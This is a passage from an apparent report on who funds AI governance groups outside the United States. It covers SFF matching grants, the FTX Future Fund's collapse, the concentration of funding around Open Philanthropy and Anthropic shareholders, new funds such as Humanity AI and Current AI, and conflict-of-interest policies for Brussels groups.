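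The round also paid for things that Open Philanthropy's published grants mostly did not. All six recommendations were for general support, and none of the three European groups appears among Open Philanthropy's published grants for the arenas. In this one round, the six recipients together received about a third of what Open Philanthropy is known to have given the arenas over several years.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to support applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if others are not. This may have helped The Future Society, the Simon Institute and the Legal Safety Lab, which each had backing from only one of the three panels. A committee that required broad agreement might have turned them down.

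Some of the money depended on groups raising funds from other donors. SaferAI and the AI Standards Lab had to raise $211,000 between them to receive the same amount from Tallinn. GovAI chose much harder terms, which give it 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it would have to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full pledge of $696,000. These matches encourage groups to find more donors, but they are least useful where few other donors exist.

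Giving the Survival and Flourishing Fund more money would not necessarily help the arenas much. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports the fund's simulation of how its evaluators would have allocated another $15 million. The Future Society would have received $160,000 and SaferAI $240,000, together 2.7 per cent of the total and half the arenas' share of the actual round. The published list leaves out some small amounts, and evaluators could choose only among applicants. Still, the simulation suggests that a lack of well-known applicants limits the fund's spending on the arenas more than a lack of money does.

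### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders. It opened early in 2022 and quickly became one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks. When FTX went bankrupt that November, the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Groups that had already been paid worried that they might have to return the money, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover recent gifts.

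Nobody seems to have published a full list of what governance groups outside the United States lost, but the known grants show that two of them relied on FTX. By July 2022 Longview, then based in London, had $15 million from FTX's Future Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*. The Future Fund had also awarded $820,000 to the Simon Institute in Geneva. Longview works on several risks, so much of its $15 million was probably not for AI governance, and it isn't clear how much of either group's FTX money was still unpaid when FTX failed.

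Open Philanthropy became the main replacement funder for both organisations. It reports giving Longview $15,961,273 in general support in October 2024, slightly more than the FTX money, and another $4,020,258 in an undated grant. It also became the Simon Institute's largest known donor. FTX's collapse left both organisations more reliant on the funder that already dominated the field.

Tallinn's giving also rose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds worth about $18 million in 2022 and $42 million in 2023, including $9.6 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised. The fund doesn't say that it was replacing FTX money. Its total fell to about $24 million in 2024, so a group that hired staff with a 2023 grant could not count on a similar one the next year. The total recovered to $35 million in 2025.

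### How independent are they of Coefficient Giving?

Longview has the closest financial ties to Open Philanthropy, whose ten listed grants to it total $22.3 million. That is about four times what Open Philanthropy is known to have spent on AI governance in the four arenas. Longview describes its advice as independent, and Coefficient Giving agrees that Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund run their funds and advise donors separately. That may be true of individual decisions, but Longview would find it awkward to base its strategy on the belief that its largest known supporter was badly wrong.

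It does help to have funders who make their own judgements, because one may support work that another overlooks. Coefficient Giving admits that, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it was slow to recognise that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that research, which gave the field another source of money. One of these funders could do the same for European policy work if it hired someone who knew Brussels or Berlin well.

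The funders also share donors and advice. Coefficient Giving's staff put donors in touch with Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so someone who goes to Longview for a second opinion may have come on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz both put money into Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method. (It is separate from the Lightcone Foundation, which holds the Future of Life Institute's reserve.)

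Regranting makes the number of funders look even larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience goes through Founders Pledge's American charity, so someone adding up both funders' accounts could count it twice. Founders Pledge also made its own $100,000 grant to the centre, and Open Philanthropy had earlier given it £4 million.

Tallinn also links two of The Future Society's funders, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

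The funders' shared investments may be the biggest problem. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Macroscopic Ventures all invested in Anthropic in its early years. If its shares fell sharply, three of the field's main sources of money could shrink at the same time. The FTX collapse showed how much damage one company's failure can do, and the field has since become more dependent on Anthropic's value.

### Humanity AI and Current AI

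Humanity AI is the largest American public-interest fund for AI. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, have committed $500 million over five years, according to Almeida (2026). Almeida mentions $10 million in "aligned grants" from MacArthur, so the total seems to include grants that the members make themselves. The shared pool is therefore probably much smaller than $500 million.

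The first $8 million from the pool went almost entirely to American organisations. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 each and $3 million for a project, led by the research institute Data & Society, to hold discussions in American libraries about how people's communities use AI. Five of the ten smaller grants are mainly for policy work. They went to the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Council on Foreign Relations, the Partnership on AI and TechEquity, and total $2.5 million, or 31 per cent of the $8 million. The other five cover journalism, universities, art and community research. If the libraries project counts as governance, the share rises to 69 per cent.

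None of the descriptions mentions the EU AI Act, the UN or a standards body. The Pulitzer Center will train journalists around the world, which could help readers in Lagos or Jakarta hold AI companies to account but won't give their governments a legal expert. Humanity AI also promised a $10 million open call for the summer of 2026. If 5 per cent of the full $500 million went to the four arenas, they would receive $5 million a year, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy's published grants gave them in total.

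Current AI is more international. It began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in pledges from the French government, foundations and companies, and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its main purpose is to build things the public can use, such as datasets and open-source tools. It also aims to promote accountability, so some of the money could go to governance, but a shared dataset for African languages would fit its mission more easily than paying a lawyer in Warsaw to work on AI governance. Google is one of its supporters, which might trouble a group pressing the EU AI Office to investigate Google.

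These funds share some backers with the European AI & Society Fund. Ford has supported Humanity AI, Current AI and the European fund, whose partners also include the AI Collaborative, another part of Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, according to the European AI & Society Fund. A European rights group may therefore find that the same few American foundations finance several of the funds it applies to.

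### Money from AI companies' staff and shareholders

Anthropic went public in November 2026, as KQED reported, so many of its employees and early investors will be able to sell their shares on the open market. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but the size and timing of any grants are uncertain. Companies usually stop insiders from selling for several months after a flotation, the share price may change a lot in that time, and many donors put the proceeds into donor-advised funds and choose recipients years later.

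EA Funds, which manages pooled donations, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. If a thousandth of the lower figure went to the four arenas, they would receive $37 million a year, almost seven times Open Philanthropy's published total.

None of the published pledges seems to reserve money for Europe, the UN, the Global South or standards. Much of the new money will probably go through advisers the donors already know, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview. Longview offers tailored advice to people who give over $1 million a year and has offices in Washington, San Francisco and London, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. An engineer in San Francisco who asks Longview for advice is likely to hear about American groups first.

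EA Funds' preparations for the new money may suit smaller places better. It is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million from 2017, with a Transformative AI Fund that has full-time staff. Grants will typically be below $150,000, and anyone can apply at any time. EA Funds argues that organisations will soon be scarcer than money, and that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a founder tries at all. That amount would pay for several months of work in Nairobi. But the new fund started with only about $1 million and has no regional budget, so it can support only a few such experiments at first.

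European groups have good reasons to be careful with this money. The AI Office is already questioning Anthropic about safety incidents, and a think tank may want to argue for a fine. If Anthropic employees pay the think tank's salaries, critics will suspect it of going easy on the company, and may suspect it of helping Anthropic when it criticizes OpenAI. Groups around the UN face a similar problem after the criticism of the scientific panel's ties to AI investors. The OpenAI Foundation's money would be even more awkward for a group that works on OpenAI, because the foundation's wealth rises and falls with the company.

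Refusing all such money would be very hard, however, because even some rights funders have owned Anthropic shares. Three bought them from FTX's bankruptcy estate in 2024, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*: the Ford Foundation ($5 million), Omidyar Network ($1.5 million) and the Nathan Cummings Foundation ($1 million). The three funders wanted a chance to press the company on matters such as giving workers a say in how employers use AI, and said they would sell if the company failed to live up to its values.

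Ford's purchase was about 0.03 per cent of its $16 billion endowment, so it gave the foundation little reason to protect Anthropic. An employee whose savings are mostly in Anthropic shares has a much stronger interest in what the AI Office decides. A workable policy for a Brussels group might be to refuse gifts from AI companies and their current staff, accept money from people who have sold their shares, and publish every donor's remaining stake. The group would still have to explain taking money from Tallinn or Good Ventures, but if it refused that too, it would lose most of the catastrophic-risk funding now available in Europe.
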